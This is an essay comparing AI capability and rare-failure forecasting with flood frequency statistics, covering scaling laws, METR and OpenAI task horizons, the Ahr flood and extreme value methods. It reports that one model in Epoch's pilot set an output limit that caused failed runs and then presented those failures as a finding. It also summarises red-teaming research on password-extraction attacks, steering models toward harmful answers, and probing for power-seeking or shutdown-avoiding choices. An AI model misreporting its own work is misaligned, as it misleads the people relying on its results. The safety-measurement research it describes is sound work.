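The logistic curve's constants are also uncertain. If m could be off by 0.02 in either direction, the forecast range for the medium benchmark widens from 35–63 percent to 23–75 percent.

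The developer's own runs can't narrow that range. The largest run had a loss of 2.226, at which the curve predicts about one correct answer in 7,000 questions. All the runs lie on the flat bottom of the curve, so they contain almost no information about m or s. The developer has to use a curve fitted to other people's larger models or predict something that changes more smoothly than accuracy, such as the probability a model gives to the right answer.

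### The effect of wrong answers

Probability changes more smoothly, but converting it into a score removes much of that regularity. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues traced this effect across five model families and twelve multiple-choice benchmarks in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024). A language model gives a probability to every possible continuation of a text. To score a question, evaluators divide the probability of the correct option by the total for all the options offered. They mark the answer as correct if that option has the largest share.

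For each question, Schaeffer and colleagues measured how closely these quantities rose with training compute. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the logarithm of the correct option's probability had a correlation above 0.75 with compute for about 90 percent of questions. Dividing that probability by the total for all options reduced the share to 40 percent. Marking each answer right or wrong reduced the correlations further. The other benchmarks showed similar patterns.

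Multiple-choice accuracy is hard to predict from loss because it also depends on the probabilities a model gives the wrong options. Suppose a small model gives the right answer a probability of 2 percent and the three wrong ones 1, 0.5 and 0.5 percent, so it answers correctly. A larger model gives the right answer 4 percent but one of the wrong ones 5 percent. The larger model is better by the measure that scaling laws predict, but it gets the question wrong. To predict accuracy, a forecaster would also have to predict the probabilities of the wrong options, just as a hydrologist at a drowned weir has to know the water level both upstream and downstream.

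These correlations are for single questions, and a benchmark's average over hundreds of questions is smoother. The correlations explain why scores are harder to predict than loss, but they don't show how often whole benchmarks fail to follow a trend.

### How many tasks follow a regular trend

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) examines how scores on 46 tasks from an earlier study by Gadre and colleagues changed as loss fell. Only 18 tasks, or 39 percent, improved along a smooth, predictable curve. Of the other 28, some got worse, some reversed direction, some were very noisy or had no trend, and some stayed flat before improving abruptly.

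The text used to measure loss also affects the result, and a forecaster can't detect this from a single fitted curve. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two text collections, C4 and RedPajama. When they measured loss on C4, both groups followed the same curve on HellaSwag, a test of choosing how a passage continues. When they measured loss on code instead, the models trained on C4 appeared much better at a given loss. On CoQA, a question-answering test, switching the text reversed which group looked better.

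Ten of the tasks also appeared in a second study with a somewhat different setup. CommonsenseQA scores reversed direction in the first study but followed a clean trend in the second. BoolQ appeared to have no trend in the second study, but only because the models in that study covered too narrow a range of loss. An irregular result can therefore come from the choice of models or the test format, not just from the task. Lourie and colleagues limit their conclusion to current practice and think better methods may overcome some of these problems.

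### Borrowing a curve from other models

Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, fitted a separate logistic curve to each of 66 tasks, using models with 90 million to 1 billion parameters, and predicted the scores of training runs left out of the fit. They gave each curve the run's true loss, so all the error came from converting loss into a score.

The average error was 3.56 percentage points. It was about four times as high for two unfamiliar model families, Pythia and OLMo-Hybrid, as for runs that differed from the fitted ones only in their random starting point. A formula that allows a break also had larger errors on the unfamiliar families. OLMo-Hybrid combines a transformer with a different kind of network, but the unfamiliar models also differed in size and training text, so it is unclear how much of the extra error came from their design.

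An error of 3.56 points is hard to judge without knowing how much the scores vary. Hu and colleagues therefore compared the logistic curve with a crude method that predicts each task's average score for every model. On HellaSwag, the crude method was off by 6.6 points and the curve by 4.0. On MMLU, the exam benchmark, the errors were 3.9 and 3.6 points, so the curve was barely more accurate even when given the exact loss.

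Their alternative is a neural network that predicts the rest of a training run from its first fifth. It uses the scores so far and the loss on each token, which contains more information than the average loss. Its average error was 1.99 points. A version that ignored loss and saw only the early scores still beat the logistic curve on nine of the ten benchmarks reported separately. That version had the advantage of using the run's own scores, which the logistic curve didn't. Even so, a few real scores from a model seem to predict its later scores better than a conversion curve fitted to other runs. But those scores become available only after the run has started, and extending the first fifth to the end of the run is only a fivefold extrapolation.

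Some evidence supports conversion curves. In the same tests, the logistic curve was off by 1.6 points on SocialIQA and 1.7 on WinoGrande, compared with 2.4 and 3.5 for the crude method. Lourie and colleagues cite several studies in which models with the same loss tended to get the same scores, even when they differed in size or amount of training data. Pooling model families can also help, as the 85 percent result from Ho and colleagues' time-horizon conversion showed.

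Gadre and colleagues found that average scores over many tasks are more regular than scores on individual tasks. But an error in the predicted loss moves most of the predicted scores in the same direction, so averaging doesn't remove it. A developer also can't use a good forecast of the average to predict whether a model will acquire one particular ability, dangerous or useful.

### Work inside OpenAI

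Forecasters have the least data for the last step, converting benchmark scores into useful work. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025) introduced METR's time horizon because the practical meaning of benchmark scores was unclear. Expressing a score in human hours makes it easier to interpret, but the hours still refer to test tasks.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) covers tasks that the company's researchers gave to coding agents. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the estimated share of these tasks that the agents completed without human help.

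| Estimated time for a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from OpenAI's data and similar figures from Google that forecasts based on benchmarks greatly overstate what AI can do in real work. His measure is the length of task that AI completes 80 percent of the time. For the same models, the length inferred from benchmarks is 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. For the best models of 1 September, he puts the benchmark figure at 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's figure, which would be about 12 minutes. He also finds that the gap is growing.

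Naam's figure of 26.7 hours comes from converting scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into time horizons, not from a METR measurement. The conversion magnifies small errors, and the figure is probably too high. In November, Kinniment and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, but at 50 percent success. Horizons at 80 percent are usually much shorter, by a factor of ten for Claude Opus 4.6.

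The choice of 80 percent also greatly affects OpenAI's side of the comparison. METR's formula can be fitted to the two rows of the table above, using 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the two groups' typical task lengths.

| Horizon implied by OpenAI's figures | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent success | 51 min | 2 h 13 min |
| 80 percent success | 13 min | 16 min |

The 80 percent horizon in October is close to Naam's 12 minutes and has hardly grown since March. But the 50 percent horizon doubled about every five months over the same period, not much slower than the 131-day doubling time in one of METR's estimates. The two rows differ so much because the fitted curve has flattened, an effect METR has acknowledged in its own horizons. The 80 percent horizon here is also an extrapolation to tasks far shorter than those in either group.

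At 50 percent success, METR's 27-hour horizon is about 12 times OpenAI's internal horizon. Early in the year, the ratio was about 14, based on METR's 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's March figure. These are rough comparisons between different companies' models, and METR changed its tasks in between. They support Naam's claim that benchmark horizons are much longer than horizons for real work, but not his claim that the gap is growing.

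### Whether the definitions match

Some of the twelvefold gap may come from differences in what METR and OpenAI count. OpenAI described its method in *Research acceleration* (September 2026). It has since updated the method, so some details may differ in the November figures.

| | METR's time horizons | OpenAI's internal data |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | A fixed set that a program can score | Whatever researchers gave to agents |
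| Task length | Mostly timed with skilled people, otherwise estimated | Estimated |
| Success | The model passes the check on its own | Judged by an AI classifier; November's figures count only tasks done without human help |
| Unclear outcomes | Rare, because a program scores the answers | Left out in the September report |

The models METR tests work alone, so the November figures are the closer match. The September figures included tasks in which a person had stepped in, as happened in more than half of the successful 4-to-8-hour tasks over the preceding six months. A task that needed help is also not necessarily a failure. OpenAI estimated that agents completed 25 percent of complex inference coding tasks (writing code for running finished models) unaided. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents fail the other 75 percent, but people may have helped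 them finish some of those. Researchers may also intervene because they have changed their minds, which never happens in a benchmark.

Task lengths may not match either, since METR's human times are probably longer than an expert would need. If OpenAI estimates how long its own researchers would need, a task that METR lists as 9 hours might count as 3 hours at OpenAI. A threefold difference would reduce the twelvefold gap to fourfold.

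Some research tasks may also be impossible, an objection that Naam's critics have raised. If no one could do a tenth of the tasks that researchers assign, an agent would have to complete 89 percent of the possible ones to succeed on 80 percent of all tasks. With the steepness implied by OpenAI's October figures, this would cut the 80 percent horizon by about two thirds and the 50 percent horizon by less than a third. If a fifth of the tasks were impossible, no agent could have an 80 percent horizon.

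A shift in the mix of tasks can change the success rate even if the models stay the same. From August to mid-October, OpenAI estimated that agents succeeded unaided on 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, compared with 25 percent for writing inference code. If an equal mix of the two shifted to 70 percent monitoring, overall success would rise from 52 to 63 percent. OpenAI's September report found that researchers were using agents more for monitoring, which raises the measured success rate, but were also handing over longer and more demanding tasks, which lowers it. OpenAI warns that its figures don't isolate improvements in the models.

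### Epoch's test on its own work

Epoch AI avoided some of these problems by giving every model the same real tasks. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (October 2026), Hong, Burnham and Bye reported results on work that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research. They judged the output by the criteria they would apply to a colleague. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the criteria on average.

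That number can't be compared with OpenAI's 46 percent, which is the share of tasks completed. A model could meet 65 percent of the criteria on every task without completing any task, and Hong and colleagues say all of this work would have needed revision or been rejected. The unmet criteria can be the important ones. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit so low that 22 percent of the runs returned no answer, then reported the failures as a finding about the models it was testing.

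The test also becomes harder as models improve. Epoch removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that work. Removing tasks that models have mastered lowers the average score, so the average could stay flat over several rounds even if models are improving.

Epoch repeated the exercise in November with six models, including newer versions of the two leaders. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six met the standard for an employee. Fable 5.2 scored 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent, although the two are roughly tied at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index. A forecaster could not have foreseen that 17-point difference even from perfect predictions of both index scores.

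## Estimating events rarer than any on record

Forecasts of average performance leave out failures that happen once in a million uses, and those may matter most for safety. If 10,000 test prompts produce no dangerous answers, the true failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, at the usual 95 percent confidence. At that rate, a billion prompts would produce 300,000 dangerous answers. Hydrologists can't wait for a thousand-year flood, so they measure the size of ordinary floods and extrapolate to larger ones. AI researchers have begun to use the same method.

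### From annual peaks to return periods

Hydrologists usually take the highest discharge of each year and rank these annual peaks. In a record of M years, a common rule (the Weibull plotting position) gives the i-th largest peak a yearly exceedance probability of i/(M + 1). The largest of 74 peaks therefore gets a return period of 75 years. This estimate is very rough, since the true return period lies between about 25 and 1,400 years in nine cases out of ten.

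If the return period is T years and the years are independent, the chance of at least one larger flood in n years is

1 − (1 − 1/T)^n

A house at the edge of a 100-year flood zone has a 1 − 0.99^30, or about 26 percent, chance of flooding at least once during a 30-year mortgage. Over 100 years the chance is 63 percent, and even a 1,000-year flood has a 3 percent chance of occurring within 30 years. These figures assume that the flood's return period stays the same throughout, which a changing climate makes doubtful.

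### The theorem behind the curve

To estimate floods larger than any on record, hydrologists fit a curve to the ranked peaks, often choosing its form from extreme value theory. Suppose a river has n floods a year, all independent and drawn from the same distribution, and F(x) is the probability that a single flood stays below x. The probability that the year's highest flood stays below x is then F(x)^n. If the suitably rescaled maxima converge to a distribution as n grows, that distribution must be one of three types. The generalized extreme value (GEV) distribution combines all three.

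Koutsoyiannis, in *On the Appropriateness of the Gumbel Distribution in Modelling Extreme Rainfall*, gives the formula for the flood with return period T. In slightly different notation, it is

x = μ + (σ/ξ) × (e^(ξz) − 1), where z = −ln(−ln(1 − 1/T))

The location μ sets the general level of the annual peaks, and the scale σ sets their spread. The shape ξ controls how fast floods grow as they become rarer. When ξ is zero, the formula reduces to μ + σz, the Gumbel distribution. Because z is almost equal to ln T for long return periods, every tenfold increase in return period then adds about the same amount of water. When ξ is positive, each tenfold increase adds more than the last, and the distribution has a heavy tail. When ξ is negative, floods approach an upper limit.

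Two simple cases show where the shape comes from. If a single flood exceeds y with probability e^(−y), the highest of n floods, minus ln n, stays below x with probability

(1 − e^(−x)/n)^n, which tends to exp(−e^(−x))

That is a Gumbel distribution. If a single flood instead exceeds y with probability y^(−1/ξ), which falls more slowly, the highest of n floods divided by n^ξ stays below x with probability

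(1 − x^(−1/ξ)/n)^n, which tends to exp(−x^(−1/ξ))

That is the heavy-tailed type. The theorem gives a family of curves, but which curve is right depends on how the probability of a single flood falls off at sizes larger than any on record.

Koutsoyiannis also doubts that nature meets the theorem's assumptions. A site has perhaps 10 to 100 storms or floods a year, but he shows that for two common distributions, even the maxima of a million events depart visibly from the Gumbel curve. Storms in different seasons follow different distributions. When he took a distribution whose maxima normally approach the Gumbel type and let its scale vary at random, the maxima had a heavy tail.

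### A small change in shape

Suppose that the location is 100 and the scale is 30, in any unit of discharge.

| Return period | Shape 0 | Shape 0.2 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 111 | 111 | under 1% |
| 10 years | 168 | 185 | 11% |
| 100 years | 238 | 326 | 37% |
| 1,000 years | 307 | 547 | 78% |

The two curves are almost the same for the floods that make up most of a record. But engineers who assume a shape of 0 will expect the river to exceed a flow of 307 only once in 1,000 years. If they build a dike for that flow and the true shape is 0.2, the river will exceed it about once in 77 years.

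Fifty years of data are too few to tell which shape is right. Koutsoyiannis cites a formula that gives the usual shape estimate a variance of 0.5633/m when the true shape is zero, where m is the number of years. With 50 years, the standard error is 0.11. A shape estimate one standard error too high would raise the estimated 1,000-year flood in the example from 307 to 410, and one too low by the same amount would reduce it to 245. Both figures assume the location and scale are exactly right. Reducing the standard error to 0.02 would take about 1,400 years of data.

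Heavy tails are also often hard to detect in short records. Koutsoyiannis examined 136 years of maximum daily rainfall in Athens, which have an estimated shape of 0.185 and clearly don't fit a Gumbel distribution. When he split the record into four periods of 34 years, a standard test failed to reject the Gumbel distribution in three of them. He then simulated 1,000 records of 34 years from the heavy-tailed curve, and the test missed the heavy tail in 76 percent. Greek engineers designed most of the country's dam spillways for a return period of 10,000 years. At that return period, the Gumbel curve for Athens gives only half as much rain as the heavy-tailed one, even when fitted to all 136 years.

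This evidence is about rain, but the statistical problem is the same for floods. *Understanding Heavy Tails of Flood Peak Distributions* (Merz, 2022) reports that flood peaks often have heavy tails and that it is very difficult to predict how heavy they are.

### Lengthening the record

Since waiting is impractical, hydrologists look for information beyond the gauge record. EGU's *Doing flood frequency hydrology in a non-stationary climate* (2026) describes an approach, led by Ralf Merz and Günter Blöschl, that uses older floods, similar catchments nearby, and the separate frequencies of different types of flood.

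Regional pooling combines the records of many sites, estimating the average separately for each site and the shape, which is hardest to estimate, from all of them together. Koutsoyiannis reanalysed 95,000 station-years of annual rainfall maxima from 2,645 stations, about 90 percent of them in the United States, and estimated a shape of 0.13. In 1961, the hydrologist David Hershfield had noticed that no maximum in the collection was more than 15 standard deviations above its station's mean, and had mistakenly used that figure to estimate the greatest rainfall physically possible. Koutsoyiannis found no sign of a limit. The largest of 95,000 values from a heavy-tailed distribution would be expected to be about 15 standard deviations above the mean, and a value that large has a return period of about 60,000 years.

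Neighbouring stations often record the same storm, so 95,000 pooled station-years contain less information than 95,000 independent years. Pooling also requires the stations to be similar enough that their distributions have the same shape, which is hard to check.

Evidence of old floods can extend the record at the site itself. Chronicles and marks on buildings show how high the water rose before the gauge was installed, and hydrologists estimate discharges from those levels, with some error. Floods also leave layers of sediment. The German science news service idw reports that a team from Leipzig University found deposits in the Ahr floodplain from the floods of 2021, 1910 and 1804, and from a previously unidentified flood. Christoph Zielhofer, who led the study, says floods of this kind are "not the exception but the rule" there over centuries to millennia.

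Chronicles don't give a peak flow for every year, so hydrologists need a method that can use incomplete records. *Guidelines for Determining Flood Flow Frequency* (England, Cohn and colleagues, 2019), known as Bulletin 17C, describes the standard US method. Suppose a river has a 50-year gauge record, and chronicles mention every flood above 400 m³/s in the 150 years before it. They mention only one, and high-water marks place its peak between 500 and 700 m³/s. Bulletin 17C represents that year's peak by the range 500 to 700, and the peak in each of the other 149 years by the range 0 to 400. Statisticians call such values censored, because they are known only to lie within a range. The 149 years without a large flood provide considerable evidence about how rare large floods are.

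Bulletin 17C fits the log-Pearson type III distribution rather than the GEV, and determines the curve from the mean, standard deviation and skew of the logarithms of the peaks. The Expected Moments Algorithm starts with a provisional curve. For each year whose peak is known only to lie within a range, it calculates the average contribution that a peak in that range would make to these statistics if the provisional curve were right. It then recomputes the statistics, draws a new curve, and repeats until the curve stops changing. England and Farmer (2018), in *Confidence Intervals for Bulletin 17C Flood Frequency*, note that the algorithm makes full use of historical floods and flood deposits. ASFPM's *USGS Publishes Bulletin 17C, “Guidelines for Determining Flood Flow Frequency”* adds botanical evidence to these sources, such as scars that floating debris leaves on trees.

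Bulletin 17C also screens for unusually small annual peaks and treats them as censored, because they can distort the fitted curve for the largest floods. Failures on very short tasks can similarly distort METR's time horizons. According to ASDSO's *Guidelines for Determining Flood Flow Frequency (Bulletin 17C)*, the guideline needs at least 10 years of gauge data and doesn't cover rivers that reservoirs or other changes have appreciably altered.

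### The Ahr flood of July 2021

In July 2021, heavy rain flooded the Ahr valley in Germany. Rhein and Kreibich (2025) count 190 deaths nationwide, 134 of them in the valley. The water spread far beyond the area marked on the official map for an extreme flood.

Before the July 2021 flood, the official estimate of the 100-year discharge at the Altenahr gauge was 241 m³/s, according to Heimatjahrbuch Kreis Ahrweiler's *Das Ahr-Hochwasser im Juli 2021* (2023). The highest discharge measured there was 236 m³/s, in June 2016. The 2021 flood destroyed the gauge before its peak could be measured. KIT (2021) suggested soon afterwards that the peak might have been similar to that of the 1910 flood, at about 500 m³/s. A later reconstruction from high-water marks put it between 1,000 and 1,200 m³/s, more than four times the official 100-year estimate.

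The valley had flooded on this scale before. Floods killed 64 people in 1804 and 57 in 1910, according to Deutschlandmuseum's *Flooding in the Ahr Valley*, and in the 1920s the regional government planned flood defences, which it never built. But the flood maps used only flows measured after 1947, as KIT noted. Estimates for older floods were available by 2014, when Roggenkamp and Herget published reconstructed discharges for five of them, including those of 1804 and 1910.

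Vorogushyn, Apel and colleagues (2022), in *Analyse der Hochwassergefährdung im Ahrtal unter Berücksichtigung historischer Hochwasser*, calculated how much difference those floods would have made. They fitted a GEV distribution to the 74 annual peaks from 1946 to 2019, then repeated the fit with the five historical floods included. Neither fit included the 2021 flood. They assumed its discharge was 1,090 m³/s, the same as their central estimate for the 1804 flood.

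| | Measured peaks only | With historical floods (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.06 | 0.26 |
| 100-year flood | 227 m³/s | 315 m³/s (269 to 365) |
| 1,000-year flood | 322 m³/s | 609 m³/s (465 to 795) |
| Return period of the 2021 flood | over 100 million years | about 8,700 years (2,600 to 58,700) |

To include the historical floods, Vorogushyn and colleagues adapted the method Bomers and colleagues had used on the Rhine. They filled the years between the historical floods with peaks drawn at random from the smaller measured ones, repeated this 10,000 times, and varied the discharges of the historical floods within their estimated ranges. They also started the extended record some years before 1804. A record that starts in the year of a great flood makes such floods look too frequent, because the flood is the reason the record starts there.

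The curve fitted the measured peaks very well, but it implied that the 2021 flood was practically impossible. Adding five data points changed the estimated return period by a factor of more than 10,000. This is the same kind of failure as missing the floodplain in the river example.

Even the revised curve is probably wrong. The 1804 and 1910 floods both lie outside its 90 percent interval. If a flood like that of 1804 had a return period of 8,700 years, the chance of another one by 2021 would have been only 2.5 percent. Vorogushyn and colleagues suspect that the record mixes two kinds of flood. Most of the Ahr's annual peaks come in winter, but the floods of 1804, 1910 and 2021 all came in summer, possibly because of a rare weather pattern or an unusual type of runoff. A single curve fitted to both kinds mostly reflects the ordinary winter floods, so extreme floods could be much more likely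 than the revised curve implies.

The old floods were nevertheless useful for mapping. When Vorogushyn and colleagues simulated a flood with the 1804 discharge, it covered almost the whole area that flooded in 2021. Much of the difference came from debris that blocked bridges and raised the water level. Of the 134 people who died, 69 lived in the town of Bad Neuenahr-Ahrweiler, where the official extreme-flood map had shown little danger to built-up areas. The researchers acknowledge that they can only speculate about whether a better map would have saved them.

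### Klemeš's objection

Vít Klemeš, a hydrologist at Canada's National Hydrology Research Institute, had long argued that such estimates were unsound. In *The Improbable Probabilities of Extreme Floods and Droughts*, he objects that fitting a distribution to past peaks uses no knowledge of how floods form, so even a good fit is no reason to trust the curve outside the observed range. In his view, hydrologists substitute convenient mathematics for the physical understanding they lack.

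His best example resembles the later case of the Ahr. In eastern Canada, melting snow causes most annual peaks, but occasionally a hurricane reaches the region and causes a much larger flood than snowmelt could. A 30-year record may contain no hurricanes at all. Fitting a better curve to the snowmelt floods would not help, because they contain no information about hurricanes.

Klemeš also objects to treating past frequencies as present probabilities. He points out that a perfect sine wave has a frequency distribution even though it isn't random. The usual remedy is a longer record, but the further back it goes, the less likely it is that conditions stayed the same. In *Tall Tales about Tails of Hydrological Distributions. I* (2000), he attacked the claim that more refined mathematics had made extrapolated tails more accurate than those from the empirical methods of 50 years earlier.

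Other hydrologists accept much of the criticism and change what goes into the estimate. Koutsoyiannis agrees with Klemeš that tails are highly uncertain. He replaces the Gumbel distribution, which gives the lowest estimates and is therefore the most dangerous to use, with a heavier-tailed one whose shape he takes from pooled data. Merz and Blöschl propose using hydrological reasoning to combine a site's own flood peaks with historical, regional and causal information.

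Klemeš's own alternative, in *Probability of extreme hydrometeorological events* (1993), treats an extreme as a combination of components, such as the factors that together produce a day's rainfall, and builds the extreme's distribution from all the physically plausible combinations. It aims to estimate only the order of magnitude of the probability. The Dutch GRADE simulations of the Rhine are broadly similar, although their weather generator still depends on observed weather.

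The Ahr record supports both Klemeš and his critics. Including historical floods greatly improved the estimate, as his critics would expect, but the GEV formula still couldn't account for two floods of around 1,090 m³/s in 218 years. Klemeš's objection is stronger when extreme events have a different cause from ordinary ones than when they are larger versions of the same thing, but a record of ordinary events can't easily show which case applies.

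### Forecasting rare failures of language models

A language model's answers to the same prompt vary, so it may occasionally give a harmful answer to a prompt it almost always refuses. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, submitted 313 harmful requests to several models without trying to get around their safety training. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful response to 1.6 percent of the requests when they took only its most likely answer, and at least one harmful response to 74 percent when they sampled 10,000 answers to each request.

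Each prompt has some probability of causing a failure, even if no failure occurs in testing. Measuring that probability is like recording the height of every flood, while recording only whether a failure occurred is more like noting whether the river overflowed the dike.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use these probabilities to forecast failures that a small test is unlikely to contain. They measure the probability p for each test query and convert it into a score, −ln(−ln p). They take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line to the logarithm of the fraction of queries that exceed each one. Extending the line gives the score that, say, one query in a million would exceed. A straight line corresponds to a Gumbel tail, so the method fixes the shape parameter of the scores' distribution at zero.

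The method implies that the logarithm of the highest probability shrinks by a constant factor with each tenfold increase in queries. Suppose the riskiest query in 100 has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a failure, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a one-in-a-million chance. The base-10 logarithm has gone from −9 to −6, a factor of two thirds, and the line extends as follows.

| Number of queries | Failure probability of the riskiest query |
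|---|---|
| 100 (test) | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| 1,000 (test) | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 100,000 | about 1 in 460 |
| 1,000,000 | about 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000,000 | about 3 in 10 |

A developer who saw only the test results might think this model is safe. But the forecast depends heavily on the slope. If the factor were three quarters instead of two thirds, the last figure would be about 9 percent.

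Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for help with 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, and separately on multiple-choice questions about misaligned actions, such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. For each substance, another model generated 100,000 queries. They used 100 to 1,000 of these queries to forecast the results of 10,000 to 90,000 others. To forecast the risk of at least one failure across a whole deployment, they reused some queries to reach totals of up to 500,000.

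The table gives the average error in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 is a factor of ten. The baseline assumes that the scores of all queries, including ordinary ones, follow a normal distribution.

| Forecast | Extreme value method | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Failure probability of the riskiest query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a risk threshold (1,000 test queries) | 0.76 | 4.04 |
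| Chance of at least one failure in deployment (1,000 test queries) | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Share of system prompts that cause a misaligned choice | 1.05 | 4.10 |

The first three rows are for dangerous substances. The extreme value method is clearly better, but its average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of 50. Jones and colleagues also report that 72 percent of the forecasts for the riskiest query were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28 percent must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Most of the probabilities were tiny, so the average absolute errors were still below 0.02.

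The direction of the errors is more reassuring, because the method underestimated the riskiest query's probability in only 34 percent of cases, compared with 72 percent for the baseline.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful text, which takes little compute but misses other wordings of the same content. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers and checked them for key information. The average error was 0.17 orders of magnitude, and 75 percent of the forecasts correctly predicted whether the riskiest query's probability of eliciting that information would exceed one half.

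These results support extrapolations of up to about three orders of magnitude. Going from 1,000 test queries to a billion means extrapolating over six. This assumes that the line on a logarithmic plot stays straight twice as far as Jones and colleagues could check, although they consider it only slightly more extrapolation.

### When the test contains only ordinary floods

The method assumes that test queries and deployment queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues say they did not study cases where the distributions differ, such as when attackers adapt their queries to the model. Prompts that work can also become more common because people share them, whereas a storm doesn't become more likely because an earlier one caused a flood.

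Even if the distributions match, a small sample may contain none of the dangerous kind of query. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, separate this problem from other sources of error. Random variation in the highest test scores usually makes the forecast too high, partly because the Weibull plotting position understates how rare the top score is likely to be. This may help explain why Jones and colleagues found more overestimates than underestimates. Curvature in the tail can make the forecast too high or too low, and a sample that misses a kind of query makes it too low.

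They demonstrated the last case with a model instructed to keep a password secret. Only 0.32 percent of the prompts were attacks that a computer had optimised to extract it, so a test set of 44 prompts has about an 87 percent chance of containing none. When it contains none, the other prompts determine the line, which passes far below the risk from the optimised attacks, the equivalent of the hurricanes in Klemeš's example.

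Real prompts produced similar errors. Schwarzer and Niekum took user prompts marked as toxic and measured the probability that a model's answer would begin with an offensive word. The forecast underestimated the highest risk for all eleven models tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, which they chose because the error was large, a forecast from 250 prompts to 2,050 others, only about eight times as many, was too low by a factor of about 60.

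Jones and colleagues extrapolated much further with fewer underestimates, probably in part because their queries were more alike. For each substance, one model generated all the queries from the same instruction, whereas real users send many kinds of prompt. A developer should therefore trust the method more for a narrow, well-defined type of request than for all of a chatbot's traffic.

A forecast can still be far off when the test set closely matches the expected traffic. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that, if the deployment is large enough, the highest risks in two distributions can differ by an arbitrarily large amount even when the distributions are almost identical by standard measures. When they drew the password test only from the mildest family of attacks and the deployment prompts from the others, the squared forecast error more than quadrupled.

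Their remedy is to train the model until the forecast becomes accurate. They repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small test set and a large deployment set, and adjust the model to reduce the forecast's error. This cut the squared error about 60-fold in the password experiment. But without a safeguard, training improved the forecast partly by making the model leak more. The training also needs examples of the dangerous prompts, so it can't protect against kinds nobody has thought of.

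Each prompt's risk can also be measured with fewer samples. Angell and colleagues modify a model's internal activations to make harmful answers more common, sample from the modified model, and weight each answer by how much less likely the original model was to produce it. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000. They also found that harmless-looking changes in wording could shift a request's risk by several orders of magnitude, so a test set with only one wording of each request can miss a dangerous one. Even so, their extreme value forecasts accurately predicted the average and worst risk on unseen requests.

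Developers can also replace artificial prompts with real conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) uses a uniform sample of past traffic to forecast how often new models will misbehave. For 60 combinations of behavior and release, covering GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the correlation between the logarithms of the predicted and actual rates was 0.91. Some of that correlation may only reflect that certain behaviors are always more common than others. A stricter test compares the forecast with the assumption that the previous model's rate would continue. The forecast was more accurate for 8 of the 11 behaviors whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the 9 whose rates changed less. Using real conversations makes the test more representative, but a sample of a million will probably still miss a failure that occurs once in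 a hundred million.

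## Extending a trend when the conditions behind it change

A 100-year flood has a 26 percent chance of occurring within 30 years only if its yearly probability stays at 1 percent. Hydrologists call this assumption stationarity. In *Return period analysis of weakly non-stationary processes with trends*, Calvani and Perona (2026) define it as a probability distribution that stays the same over time. A stationary river can still have wet and dry years, because only the odds have to stay fixed.

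AI time horizons have risen for as long as anyone has measured them, so forecasters can't treat them as stationary. But forecasters who extend a doubling time into the future still assume that the growth rate is constant. Hydrologists have argued for nearly two decades about when to stop assuming that the average flood is constant, and much of their argument also applies to the growth rate of AI time horizons.

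### The dispute over stationarity

In *Stationarity Is Dead* (2008), Milly and colleagues argued that human-caused climate change was altering rainfall and river flow so much that water managers should stop planning as if past frequencies would continue. *Nonstationary weather and water extremes* (Slater, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) reports that the heaviest one-day and five-day rainfalls have increased at about two thirds of stations worldwide, more than chance would explain. Reservoirs, water abstraction and changes in land cover also alter river flows.

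The critics questioned how changes in rivers were inferred and modelled, but did not deny that rivers change. Koutsoyiannis and Montanari objected in 2015 to inferring a changed distribution from a trend in a short record, because river flows are correlated over long periods and can drift for decades without any change in the underlying probabilities. Serinaldi and Kilsby argued in the same year that fitting a distribution that changes over time to a short record can increase uncertainty. Slater and colleagues summarise their view as being that a stationary model may be the better choice when the form of the model or the cause of the change is uncertain. *Risks from dismissing stationarity* (2014) adds that long records contain many local trends that later reverse, and that nobody had yet verified recent projections of future water conditions.

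Extending a fitted trend line can give a worse estimate than assuming no change. Suppose a gauge has recorded 30 annual peaks that vary independently around a fixed average, and a hydrologist wants to estimate the average peak 30 years after the record ends. The mean of the record has a standard error of 0.18 times the standard deviation of the peaks. A straight line fitted to the record and extended to that year has a standard error of 0.96 times the standard deviation, about five times as large, because a small error in the slope causes a larger error in the estimate the further the line is extended.

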